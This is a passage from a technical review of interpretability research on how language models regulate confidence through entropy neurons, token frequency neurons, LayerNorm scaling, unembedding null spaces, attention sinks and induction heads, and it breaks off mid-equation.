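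This comparison is more informative than the earlier one by Gurnee and colleagues, whose control group excluded neurons with large norms. The random neurons here were not matched for norm either, but a long output vector alone does not produce a high mediated share, because a long vector pointing in an ordinary direction would also increase the direct effect. Matching for norm would still have been worthwhile, because part of the change in s grows with the square of the vector's length, while the direct contribution to the logits grows only linearly.

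### The directions that the unembedding matrix ignores

Stolfo and colleagues suspected that a neuron with large output weights could have so little direct effect because U does not preserve every direction of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, U has far more outputs than inputs, so it could preserve them all, and the researchers used a singular value decomposition to check whether it does.

This decomposition describes a matrix as a set of separate channels. It finds 768 directions v₁, v₂, …, v₇₆₈ in the residual stream, all at right angles to each other, and for each one a singular value σⱼ that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies it:

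U vⱼ = σⱼ aⱼ

Here aⱼ is a pattern of logits of length 1. The directions are sorted from the largest singular value to the smallest. Suppose a matrix has only three channels, with singular values of 10, 5 and 0.01. A neuron that adds a vector of length 2 along the first direction changes the logits by a vector of length 20. Adding the same length along the third direction changes them by only 0.02. Both additions contribute equally to the squared length of the residual stream, so a neuron can write along the third direction to change s while barely changing the logits directly.

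In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of U drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755 of 768. U therefore maps about a dozen directions to almost zero, and these form its effective null space. Stolfo and colleagues found that all six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space. They call the null space striking because it seems to reduce the model's capacity to represent information.

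One of the dozen directions is probably a by-product of how they prepared the weights. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual stream, so the direction in which all 768 entries are equal cannot affect the logits, and the standard preparation sets U's response to it to zero. They also removed from U anything that raises all logits equally, since this doesn't change the softmax output. A "null" direction is therefore one that doesn't affect the probabilities, which is the relevant sense here.

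To compare neurons, Stolfo and colleagues calculated how much of each neuron's output weights lies in the effective null space. With V₀ as the matrix whose columns are the last k directions, the score is

ρᵢ = ‖V₀ᵀwᵢ‖ / ‖wᵢ‖

A score of 1 means the neuron writes only into the effective null space, and 0 means it writes entirely outside it. For GPT-2 Small, with k set to 12, a vector in a random direction would score about √(12/768), or 0.125.

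Like the mediated share, ρ is easy to misread as a percentage. If the output weights have length 5, with a part of length 4 inside the null space and a part of length 3 outside it, ρ is 0.8. The outside part still has 60% of the full length, and the neuron can have a considerable direct effect if that part lies along a direction that U amplifies strongly.

In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the highest mediated shares. This agreement follows partly from the algebra. If U maps a neuron's output weights to nearly zero, the direct effect must be small, and any remaining effect must come through s. The experiment also showed that training produces such neurons and that ablating them noticeably changes the loss, neither of which the algebra guarantees.

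### Differences between models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis in other model families, including LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. For these models they defined the effective null space as the last 1% of directions, which is 40 of 4,096 in LLaMA2 7B. Each model had a group of last-layer neurons that wrote mainly into this space, but much more of their effect passed through LayerNorm in some models than in others.

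| Model | Tokens tested | Mediated share for entropy neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 25,600 | about 80% |
| Phi-2 | 12,800 | about 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 7,680 | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M | 25,600 | about 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | 7,680 | about 30–40% |

Pythia 1B was also in the lower range. In Pythia and Gemma, freezing the scale preserves more than half of the average effect, so these neurons are entropy neurons only in a weaker sense. They write into the right directions and act partly through s, but they also change the logits directly.

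Neither the type of normalization nor the sharing of one matrix between input and output can explain the gap. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm while LLaMA2 and Gemma use RMSNorm, and each pair has one model in the high group and one in the low group. GPT-2 and Gemma share the matrix while LLaMA2 and Pythia do not, and these pairs are also split between the groups. The 1% cut-off may explain part of the gap, because it selects the weakest directions in every model but does not ensure that they are equally weak. Where the smallest singular values are well above zero, a neuron can have a high ρ and still change the logits.

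For LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues also checked directly whether the neurons change confidence without changing the prediction. They ablated last-layer neurons over 4,000 tokens and recorded the change in entropy and how often the most likely token changed. Ablating neurons with a high mediated share markedly changed entropy but rarely changed the most likely token.

TE and DE use absolute values, so they don't show the direction of a neuron's effect. When the experimenters kept the activation of the strongest of these neurons, 31.3228, from rising above its average, entropy fell significantly. Loss rose on tokens the model had predicted wrongly and fell on those it had predicted correctly. The neuron therefore makes the model less confident in both cases, which reduces loss on wrong predictions and increases it slightly on correct ones.

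In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) extended parts of this work to newer models that answer questions from a supplied text. In three open models, ablating the 30 last-layer neurons with the lowest logit variance consistently lowered the entropy of the generated answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it. This supports the claim that the low-variance neurons raise entropy, and extends the evidence from ordinary web text to generated answers. But they did not freeze the LayerNorm scale, so their result does not show how much of the effect LayerNorm mediates.

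In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) did freeze it, in Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the residual stream from a large set of directions, called latents, of which only a few should be active at a time. They wanted to know why some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens. At the last layer, only 0.4% of all latents, but 40% of the frequently active ones, had more than a fifth of their input weights' length in the final ten singular directions of U.

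They then removed the residual stream's component along some of these directions. For several latents, this changed entropy much more than it did for 50 random latents, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. The change in entropy was substantially smaller when they froze the RMSNorm scale. The activity of latent 14325 and of latent 13748, which represents the opposite direction, also correlated strongly with output entropy.

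This experiment repeats the main test in a model family where the original neurons had given weaker results, but measures entropy instead of loss. It tests a direction rather than a neuron, and removing everything along a direction also removes what earlier layers wrote there. The result fits Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that models have global uncertainty directions that many components can use, but it cannot show which components use them.

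A more drastic way to block a neuron's effect through LayerNorm is to remove LayerNorm from the model. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, ablating entropy neurons in a model without LayerNorm changes neither entropy nor loss.

### Dropout as a possible cause

Stolfo and colleagues suggest that training leaves part of the residual stream with almost no effect on the unembedding matrix's output partly because of dropout. Dropout sets a random selection of values in the network to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot depend too much on any one of them. This encourages the network to store the same information in several places. The researchers expected this redundancy to make the rows of U more dependent on each other, which would leave some directions unused.

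To test the hypothesis, they compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. As the hypothesis predicts, the singular values of U were generally lower with dropout, and the difference was greatest for about the ten smallest.

The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one pair of models of the same small size and concerns the singular values of U. It does not establish that the model trained with dropout has more entropy neurons, or that LayerNorm mediates more of their effect. Stolfo and colleagues say that entropy neurons may also exist in models trained without dropout.

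Comparing other models suggests that dropout is at least not necessary for a large mediated share. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a dropout rate of 0.1, whereas Meta reported no dropout for LLaMA. If Meta also trained LLaMA2 7B without it, a mediated share of about 80% can arise with or without dropout. Liu and colleagues trained their own versions of Pythia 160M and 1.4B with and without dropout and released the models. Measuring ρ and the mediated share in these models would test the effect of dropout more directly.

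### Attention sinks use some of the same directions

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that directions in LLaMA2 that barely affect the logits can have a use other than regulating confidence.

An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the current and earlier tokens, even when none of them is relevant. Heads learn to put the surplus on a token where it does no harm, usually the first one in the text, which is called an attention sink. Because a head copies some content from wherever it attends, the content stored at the sink should interfere as little as possible with the next prediction. Directions that U maps close to zero are well suited to this.

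Cancedda divided the singular directions of U into 20 bands of 5% each and called the weakest band "dark". In LLaMA2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 (counting from 0) writes a very long vector to the residual stream of the first token, almost entirely in the dark band. The vector remains there until the last few layers, where MLPs and attention heads erase it. When Cancedda filtered the output of the layer-3 MLP, the loss stayed high until the filter let through the dark band, even when it kept the other 95% of directions.

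Cancedda then tested whether the dark band mattered for the first token or for all of them, by exchanging the filtered parts of the residual stream between different texts at the same layer and token position. Every text begins with the same special token, so this exchange scrambled the information at all positions except the first. After the exchange, the loss no longer depended sharply on the dark band, but it did when Cancedda filtered only the first token. Cancedda concluded that the main function of the dark band is to make attention sinks possible.

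Removing many other directions increases the loss only slightly, as long as the attention sink is preserved. For example, removing the 25% of directions just above the dark band after layer 12 raised the average loss from 2.47 to 2.74.

These findings do not rule out entropy neurons. Breaking the attention sinks damages the model so much that it would hide the small changes in loss from confidence regulation. Most of the exchanges also took place before the last layer, so neurons in that layer could still write to the residual stream afterwards. The two definitions of the ignored directions also differ. In LLaMA2 7B, the dark band contains about 205 directions, while the effective null space of Stolfo and colleagues consists of the weakest 40 of these.

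A neuron's layer is the best way to distinguish regulating confidence from creating an attention sink. A sink works only if later attention heads read it. No attention head comes after the last layer's MLP, so a neuron there cannot create a sink, whatever direction it writes in. Neurons in earlier layers can, including neuron 22.2882 in GPT-2 Medium, the "anti-entropy neuron", whose output the attention heads of layer 23 can read. For such a neuron, a high ρ is not enough to infer that it regulates confidence, and freezing the final LayerNorm scale would block only one of its many routes to the output.

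The Gemma 2 2B experiment gives another reason to be cautious about ρ. Some latents aligned with the effective null space had almost no influence on entropy. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that these latents track something else, possibly the attention-sink signal.

Large values in the residual stream can also serve a more general purpose through normalization. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied dimensions whose values are far larger than the rest on nearly all tokens. In the models they examined, the weight that RMSNorm applies to such a dimension after dividing is often tiny, for example 0.006 compared with an average of about 1. The dimension therefore strongly influences the divisor but contributes little to the result, as an entropy neuron does.

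Qiu and colleagues tested whether models need these large values by training versions of a 2-billion-parameter model. Capping the residual stream at 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970, and capping it at 100 made training fail. In a variant that already had gates in its attention layers, adding a learned gate after each normalization cut the largest values from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. This suggests that the large values rescale the other dimensions, and that a model needs them less when it can rescale another way. Nobody seems to have tested whether such gates also reduce the number of entropy neurons.

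Last-layer neurons cannot create attention sinks, but they may cancel the extreme values that accompany sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values through several models. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of the second-to-last layer cancels them, so this should not distort the results of Stolfo and colleagues for last-layer neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the MLP of the last layer cancels them, and in Qwen3 8B, the MLPs of the last two layers do so together.

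A neuron that takes part in this cancelling would greatly reduce the final LayerNorm scale on the sink token. If the extreme values lie in directions that U ignores, the neuron would also have a high ρ and a high mediated share, so it would pass both tests for an entropy neuron without adjusting confidence on ordinary text. This possibility matters for work on Llama 3 8B, such as *Context Copying Modulation*. Researchers could check for it by measuring each neuron's effect separately on sink tokens and on other tokens, since a neuron that only cancels the extreme values should have almost no effect on other tokens.

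## Neurons that move predictions toward or away from token frequency

Entropy neurons rescale all the logits together, which pushes the output toward equal probabilities for every token. Equal probabilities are a poor guess when a model has no information about the next token, because some tokens are far more common than others. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for last-layer neurons that instead adjust confidence by moving the output toward or away from each token's overall frequency. They called these token frequency neurons.

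### Token frequency as a fallback

The token frequency distribution, P_freq, gives each token a probability equal to its share of the tokens in the training text. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) notes that this is the prediction with the lowest loss when there is no context. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens that make up 67%, 24% and 9% of the text. A model that always outputs these percentages has an average loss of 0.83, while one that gives each token a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10.

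To measure how far an output is from this fallback, Stolfo and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P_freq ‖ P_model) = Σₜ P_freq(t) log [ P_freq(t) / P_model(t) ]

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and large when the model gives very little probability to tokens that are common overall. In the three-token example, an output of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 has a divergence of 0.16, and reversing the order to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87 raises it to 2.46.

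The experimenters worked mainly with Pythia 410M because its training text, the Pile, was public and they could count how often each token appeared in it. Across 10,000 tokens of text, the output's divergence from P_freq tended to be smaller when its entropy was higher, as one would expect if an uncertain model falls back on token frequency. But some of this correlation would arise without that fallback, because a very confident output gives almost no probability to most common tokens, so nearly any flattening of it reduces the divergence.

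There is better evidence that models store token frequencies for use at the output. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied β, the constant vector that the final LayerNorm adds. They averaged GPT-2's predictions over many contexts and compared the average with token frequency. In GPT-2 Small, removing β increased the KL divergence between the two from 0.14 to 0.83, so β pushes the output toward common tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the divergence rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, which implies that the larger model keeps most of this information elsewhere.

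β is the same for every input, so it can supply a default but cannot adjust how much the model relies on that default in a given context. A neuron could make this adjustment because its activation varies with the input.

### The frequency direction

To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues needed a pattern of logits that represents token frequency. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average over the vocabulary:

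vₜ = log P_freq(t) − mean(log P_freq)

In the example, the logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, with an average of −1.41, so v is (1, 0, −1). Adding v to three equal logits and applying softmax gives exactly the frequency distribution. Adding αv to any logits multiplies each token's probability by P_freq(t) to the power α, and softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A positive α therefore makes common tokens more likely relative to rare ones, and a negative α does the reverse.

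The test has the same form as the one for entropy neurons, but the experimenters closed a different route. After mean-ablating a neuron, they put the logits back to their original position along v. If z is the vector of original logits and z⁻ⁱ the vector after ablating neuron i, the corrected logits are

z̃⁻ⁱ = z⁻ⁱ + [ (z · v − z⁻ⁱ · v) / ‖v‖² ] v

The expression in square brackets is how far the ablation moved the logits along v, in multiples of v. Suppose the original logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the ablation changes them to 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9. The product with v falls from 2 to 0, and ‖v‖² is 2, so the correction adds v once and gives 1.9, 1.2 and −0.1. If the first token is correct, the loss is 0.41 originally, 1.21 after the ablation and 0.49 after the correction. The ablation therefore raises the loss by 0.80, and restoring the logits' original component along v reduces that increase to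 0.08.

The direct effect, DE, is the average size of the remaining change. The share mediated by token frequency is again 1 − DE/TE, which would be 0.9 for this single token.

This procedure does not freeze the LayerNorm scale. A neuron that changes the scale rescales all the logits, including their component along v, and the correction also reverses the change in that component. A high share therefore shows that much of the neuron's effect lies along the frequency direction, but not that the neuron's output weights produce that effect directly. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that token frequency neurons change the output directly. Freezing the scale as well would have tested this.

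### Results in three models

In the last layer of Pythia 410M, some neurons had a clearly positive mediated share, and ablating them changed the divergence from P_freq about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. The measurements again used 25,600 tokens from C4. For five selected token frequency neurons, ablation affected the loss substantially less when the correction held the logits fixed along v.

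This last result is less informative than the corresponding one for entropy neurons because of how the neurons were selected. Stolfo and colleagues picked the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small by their weights, but they picked token frequency neurons by the mediated share, which guaranteed that the selected neurons' effect would drop. It is still informative that some neurons have both a high share and a large effect on the divergence.

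They found them in two other models.

| Model | Highest mediated shares | Effect on divergence from P_freq |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 0.6 | comparable to that of entropy neurons |
| GPT-2 Small | about 0.6 | much smaller than that of entropy neurons |

GPT-2's training text is not public, so the researchers estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a dataset made to imitate that text. Errors in the estimated token frequency direction would tend to lower the mediated share, but they cannot easily explain why entropy neurons matter more in this model. Entropy neurons also have a large effect on the divergence, so the divergence alone cannot identify a token frequency neuron.

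In both models, some other neurons had strongly negative shares. Ablating such a neuron changes the loss more with the correction than without it, so the neuron's effect along v normally offsets part of its other effects. For instance, a neuron might raise the logit of one rare name while shifting the whole output slightly toward common tokens. Ablating it would remove the boost, which lowers the name's probability, and the shift, which raises it. Undoing only the change along v would restore the shift, leaving nothing to offset the missing boost.

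### Why neuron 23.417 suppresses common tokens

Stolfo and colleagues examined one of the Pythia 410M neurons, 23.417, more closely. When its activation rises on ordinary text, entropy increases and the output moves closer to P_freq. Ablating it made the model more confident and lowered the loss on tokens the model predicted correctly.

The neuron's output weights have a negative projection onto the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The three-token example shows how this can bring the output closer to token frequency. The table shows the effect of subtracting v = (1, 0, −1) from two sets of logits, one favouring the common token and the other the rare token.

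| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Divergence from P_freq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| after subtracting v: 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 0 |
| after subtracting v again: 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.46 |
| after subtracting v: −1, 2, 5 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.21 | 3.94 |

In the first row, the output favours the common token more than its frequency warrants, and suppressing that token corrects this. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model has this bias toward common tokens on average.

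The sign of the neuron's weights does not require such a bias. A small step against v reduces the divergence only where the output leans further toward common tokens than P_freq does. If the model's average prediction over all contexts matched P_freq, these differences would cancel out, and an equal push in every context would not help. But the neuron could still have the observed effect if it activated mainly in contexts where the output leaned toward common tokens. The plot of entropy and divergence for 23.417 covers only correctly predicted tokens, which are probably more common than average, so it does not show which explanation is right.

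### The effect on repeated text

The last two rows of the table suggest that the same neuron could also raise confidence if the model already favours a rare token. Something like this happens on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues ran Pythia 410M on 100 sequences, each containing a 100-token passage twice, so that the model could predict most of the second copy from the first. Of the six token frequency neurons they tracked, four (417, 3412, 2017 and 87, all in the last layer) had substantially higher average activation in the second copy.

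They then used clipped ablation to keep the activations from rising. Clipping neurons 417, 3412 and 87 increased entropy more than clipping the other neurons or ten random ones. These three neurons therefore make the model more confident on repeated text. Neuron 23.417 has the opposite effect on the ordinary text described above.

Clipping 23.417 slightly increased the loss on tokens the model had predicted well and reduced it more on tokens it had predicted badly, so the neuron helps a little when the copied token is right and does more harm when it is wrong. Neuron 11.2378, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, has the reverse pattern and works as a hedge. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that different mechanisms may balance each other in this setting.

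The frequency direction may explain the reversal. A repeated passage lets the model predict rare tokens confidently, and their main competitors may often be common tokens. Suppressing those common tokens would then sharpen the prediction. If so, neuron 23.417 should lower entropy mainly where the copied token is rare, and have less effect or the opposite effect where it is common. Splitting the repeated tokens by frequency would test this.

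### Closeness to token frequency as a measure of confidence

Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of confidence and use entropy and distance from P_freq as rough proxies. The table shows that these proxies can disagree about which output is more confident. An output with equal probabilities is the least confident possible, yet it diverges more from P_freq (0.27) than the confident output in the first row does. The outputs (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.12, 0.87) have the same entropy, but their divergences differ by a factor of 15.

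Distance from P_freq is better understood as measuring how much the context has changed the prediction from the default. A context can change the prediction greatly while leaving the model unsure, for example between several rare surnames. Researchers can measure confidence alone by using a different reference point. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) measures the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so an output that favours no token always counts as the least confident.

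These distances, like entropy, cannot show whether a neuron improves calibration. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the 2024 experiments as demonstrating a calibration function for both entropy neurons and token frequency neurons. This overstates the evidence for token frequency neurons. The best-studied one raises entropy in one setting and lowers it in another, and on repeated text it increases the loss on wrong predictions.

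### Token frequency in later and larger models

Later work confirms that many models represent token frequency, but it has mostly not tested whether particular neurons use it to adjust confidence. A forum post, *LLMs universally learn a feature representing token*, reports a direction in the embeddings of 20 models, ranging from 10 million to 70 billion parameters, that typically has a correlation of about 0.9 with log frequency. Adding this direction to the final vector of GPT-2 Small shifted the output toward common or rare tokens, but only when the addition was very large. This suggests that a neuron acting through this direction would need a large output to have much effect, which may be one reason token frequency neurons are weak in that model.

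*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest causal evidence in larger models. It examines outlier entries of the final vector, which have extreme values on at least half of all inputs, in eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Setting Pythia 12B's 36 outlier entries (out of 5,120) to zero reduced its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Zeroing 36 random entries had almost no effect on accuracy. In five of the eight models, the outlier entries clearly favoured common tokens.

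These entries behave much like a constant. In Pythia 12B they raised the logit of "the" by about 5 both when the model predicted "the" and when it predicted "States", where the other entries outweighed them. They therefore supply a default, as β does in GPT-2 Small, and do not adjust confidence to the context. A neuron such as 23.417 could correct this default where it is too strong, but Macocco and colleagues leave open whether the outlier entries and token frequency neurons are part of the same mechanism.

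They also found that Pythia 12B predicts common tokens too often. On logarithmic scales, the number of times it predicted a token rose with the token's frequency at a slope of 1.35, where a slope of 1 would mean proportional growth. Without the outlier entries, the slope was 0.74. The finding seems to support the explanation for the sign of 23.417, but the count includes only the model's top choice in each context. If "the" has a probability of 30% in 100 contexts and is the top choice in all of them, a perfectly calibrated model predicts it 100 times, although it occurs about 30 times. Comparing the model's average probabilities with token frequencies would be a fairer test.

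Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, mean-ablated last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M and measured the change in loss on rare tokens. About 1.7% of the neurons affected this loss far more than the trend among the others predicted, and this group emerged gradually during training. Some of these neurons promoted rare tokens and others suppressed them. In *Distributed Specialization* (2025), the same team found a similar group of about 1% in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They found no such group when they measured the loss on common tokens.

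These neurons might not be token frequency neurons. Rare tokens often have a high loss, and entropy neurons change the loss most where it is high, so the influential group could include entropy neurons. The researchers did not restore the logits along the frequency direction or freeze the LayerNorm scale. Doing both for the same neurons would show how many belong to each type.

Little is known about what activates token frequency neurons. Liu, Wang and Li found that removing any single attention head from the last two layers changed the activations of their rare-token neurons no more than removing a random head did. Removing all the heads in a layer cut the activations by 45% to 50%. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), earlier research on frequency effects had examined representations, outputs and individual neurons, but not the circuits that connect them.

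## Repeated text and the components that activate entropy neurons

Researchers know more about what activates entropy neurons. The best-studied case is neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small, which is neuron 2378 in layer 11 (counting from 0), the last of the model's 12 layers. Stolfo and colleagues described what this neuron does on ordinary text and used repeated passages to find the earlier components that activate it.

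### A small cost that prevents large losses

Stolfo and colleagues ran the model on web text from C4, kept neuron 11.2378 from rising above its average activation, and recorded how the loss changed on each token. They found that the neuron normally raises the loss slightly on tokens the model predicts correctly, but prevents a much larger loss on tokens where the model is confident in a wrong prediction.

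In one of the texts, the model strongly predicts "otherapy" after the token "Mes", which would make "Mesotherapy" (a cosmetic treatment), but the text continues differently. Neuron 11.2378 is active at this point and reduces the resulting spike in the loss.

Lowering the model's confidence can reduce the loss on a wrong prediction by much more than it raises the loss on a correct one, because a confident correct prediction already has a loss close to zero. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and a neuron lowers the probability of the favoured one from 0.99 to 0.95. If that token is correct, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.05. If it is wrong, the loss falls from 4.6 to 3.0. The neuron reduces the average loss if the favoured token is wrong more than about 2.5% of the time.

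Stolfo and colleagues call this a hedging mechanism. The pattern of losses shows that the neuron lowers confidence, but not that it does so specifically when predictions are risky, since raising the temperature equally on every token would also add a little loss to correct predictions and remove a lot from confident errors. Shuffling the neuron's activations among the tokens could test this. If the neuron responds to risky predictions, shuffling should increase the loss.

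### How induction heads continue a repetition

When a passage appears a second time, a model can often predict the next token with very high confidence, largely by using induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these attention heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely to come next.

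In small models, two heads in different layers produce this behaviour:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "sat" then contains the information that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a position that "cat" preceded. It finds "sat" and copies it into the prediction.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger models that also have MLPs, but the principle is the same.

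To find induction heads, researchers run the model on a passage of L random tokens followed by an exact copy. They then average the attention that each head pays to the position an induction head should choose. Kuleshova and colleagues give this score as

score = (1/L) Σⱼ α(L + j, j + 1)

where α(t, k) is the attention weight from position t to position k. Position L + j holds the second occurrence of the passage's token j, and position j + 1 holds the token that followed it the first time. A head that always attends to the right position has a score of 1. Using random tokens prevents ordinary knowledge of language from influencing the result.

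Stolfo and colleagues calculated this kind of score on 1,024 sequences. The three highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 Small were L5H1 (layer 5, head 1), L5H5 and L6H9.

### Clipping the neuron during a repetition

In the main experiment, Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages from C4, each repeated once, as they had for the token frequency neurons. They report using 100 sequences in the main text but 500 in an appendix. As expected, average loss and entropy were much lower in the second copy. Average activation changed substantially in four (11.584, 11.2378, 11.2123 and 11.2910) of the six entropy neurons they had selected. In both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, entropy neurons were among the last-layer neurons whose activation changed most.

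The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation in the second copy to its average from the first. Clipping neuron 11.2378 had by far the largest effect, reducing entropy by up to 70%. This neuron therefore makes the model considerably less certain during a repetition.

The percentage is large partly because entropy is already low in the second copy. In the two-token example, removing the neuron raises the top probability only from 0.95 to 0.99 but lowers entropy from 0.20 to 0.06, a drop of about 72%.

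Clipping neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 slightly increased entropy, so they make the model more confident on repeated text. This can happen when the residual stream already points against a neuron's output weights, but Stolfo and colleagues did not report whether that explains these two cases.

In this experiment, lowering the probability of the copied token could do little good. The second copy is always exact, so copying gives the right answer at every position after the first, and hedging only adds to the loss. In the model's training text, however, a phrase that occurs twice often continues in two different ways. A neuron that reduces the average loss on that text may increase it on artificial sequences.

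Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on natural repetitions, using 1,000 sequences from C4 in which the same six tokens occur twice. The token after the second occurrence could differ from the one after the first. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it to its average on random text reduced entropy by at most 20%. The neurons' activations also changed less than they had on the artificial sequences. One likely reason is that many of these neurons become more active as a repetition continues, and these repetitions were only six tokens long.

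### Switching off attention heads

To test whether induction heads activate the entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues forced a head to attend only to the first token of the sequence and recorded the neurons' activations. This usually works as an off switch because of how a head computes its output. At position t, the output is a weighted average

hₜ = Σₖ α(t, k) uₖ

where uₖ is the vector that the head would copy from position k, and the weights α(t, k) add up to 1. If all the weight is on the first token, the output is u₁ at every position and contains no information about the rest of the text. If u₁ is also short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

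Heads often do this on their own when they use the first token as an attention sink, which *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) calls a "resting" operation. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained without a special start marker also direct surplus attention to the first token, although slightly less of it.

In GPT-2 Small, forcing an induction head into this state has an advantage over setting its output to zero, because later layers regularly receive similar outputs. The three induction heads already place more than 60% of their attention on the first token on average. But the method does not guarantee an output near zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) found that in small trained models, some sinks have a vector close to zero and leave the residual stream almost unchanged, while others broadcast content to many positions. Switching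 off a head that uses a broadcasting sink would add a constant vector to the residual stream.

As a control, Stolfo and colleagues randomly chose six other heads from layers 5 and 6. These also gave the first token more than 60% of their attention on average, but had induction scores below 0.1. The researchers switched off the induction heads and the control heads one at a time and in groups of two or three.

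Switching off L5H1 reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Switching off L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but switching them off together with L5H1 brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Switching off the control heads had little effect. This shows that the induction heads, and L5H1 in particular, contribute to the neuron's activation when text repeats. Three other entropy neurons (11.584, 11.2123 and 11.2910) responded similarly to L5H1.

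L5H1 may matter most because the repeated passages are long. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that L5H1 specializes in long matches. Its induction score was below 0.3 when only the current token matched an earlier one, and rose above 0.7 when more of the preceding tokens matched too. L5H5 already scored about 0.7 with a single matching token.

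They confirmed this on natural text by changing one token to shorten a longer match to a single token. L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's remained at 0.43. Since L5H5 also attends to the right token in long repetitions, successful copying by any induction head is probably not what activates 11.2378. But L5H1 could compensate when L5H5 is off, which would hide L5H5's contribution.

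### A general signal that text is repeating

During a repetition, an induction head's output contains information about the particular token to copy, such as "sat", and may also contain a component that is the same whatever the token. Either could affect an entropy neuron. Stolfo and colleagues tried to separate the two by replacing the head's output with its average over the second half of the repeated sequences. Averaging over many different tokens removes most of the token-specific information and keeps what the outputs have in common.

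| Output of L5H1 in the second copy | Average activation of 11.2378 |
|---|---|
| Original | about 9 |
| Average output during repetition | about 8 |
| Output when attending only to the first token | about 4 |

Both replacements remove the information that L5H1 normally supplies about the next token, so the difference between 8 and 4 must come from what its outputs have in common during a repetition. This shared component accounts for about four of the five units of activation that the neuron loses when L5H1 is off. Stolfo and colleagues call it an "induction has occurred" signal and present the evidence for it as preliminary.

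However, the average could contain other information. All the averaged outputs come from positions 101 to 200, so the average also includes anything L5H1 adds late in a sequence, with or without repetition. An average over the same positions in unrepeated text would have been a useful control. The signal could also represent something closely related to repetition, such as the length of the match.

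Adding the signal to the first copy had little effect on the neuron's activation there, which suggests that the signal is not enough to activate the neuron by itself. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that a later component may combine it with a second signal, from heads that detect when the current token has occurred before, and respond only if both are present. The second signal would usually be missing in the first copy, which would explain the result. However, the researchers did not identify such a component or test the effect of these other heads.

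Another possibility, which the experiments do not rule out, is that later layers respond to a confident prediction. In the first copy, the model can predict little with confidence, so adding the average output there would not help. In the second copy, the other induction heads still supply the token to copy when one head's output is replaced with an average. If so, L5H1's common component would help later layers use that information, and the neuron would respond to confidence rather than to repetition itself.

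### Which components act on the neurons directly

L5H1 is six layers below the entropy neurons, so its effect could be direct or pass through components in between. Stolfo and colleagues investigated this with direct feature attribution, a method that Kissane and colleagues used to find which heads activate a sparse-autoencoder latent. It relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Leaving out constants, the input to neuron i is

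aᵢ · x = Σ_c (aᵢ · o_c) / s

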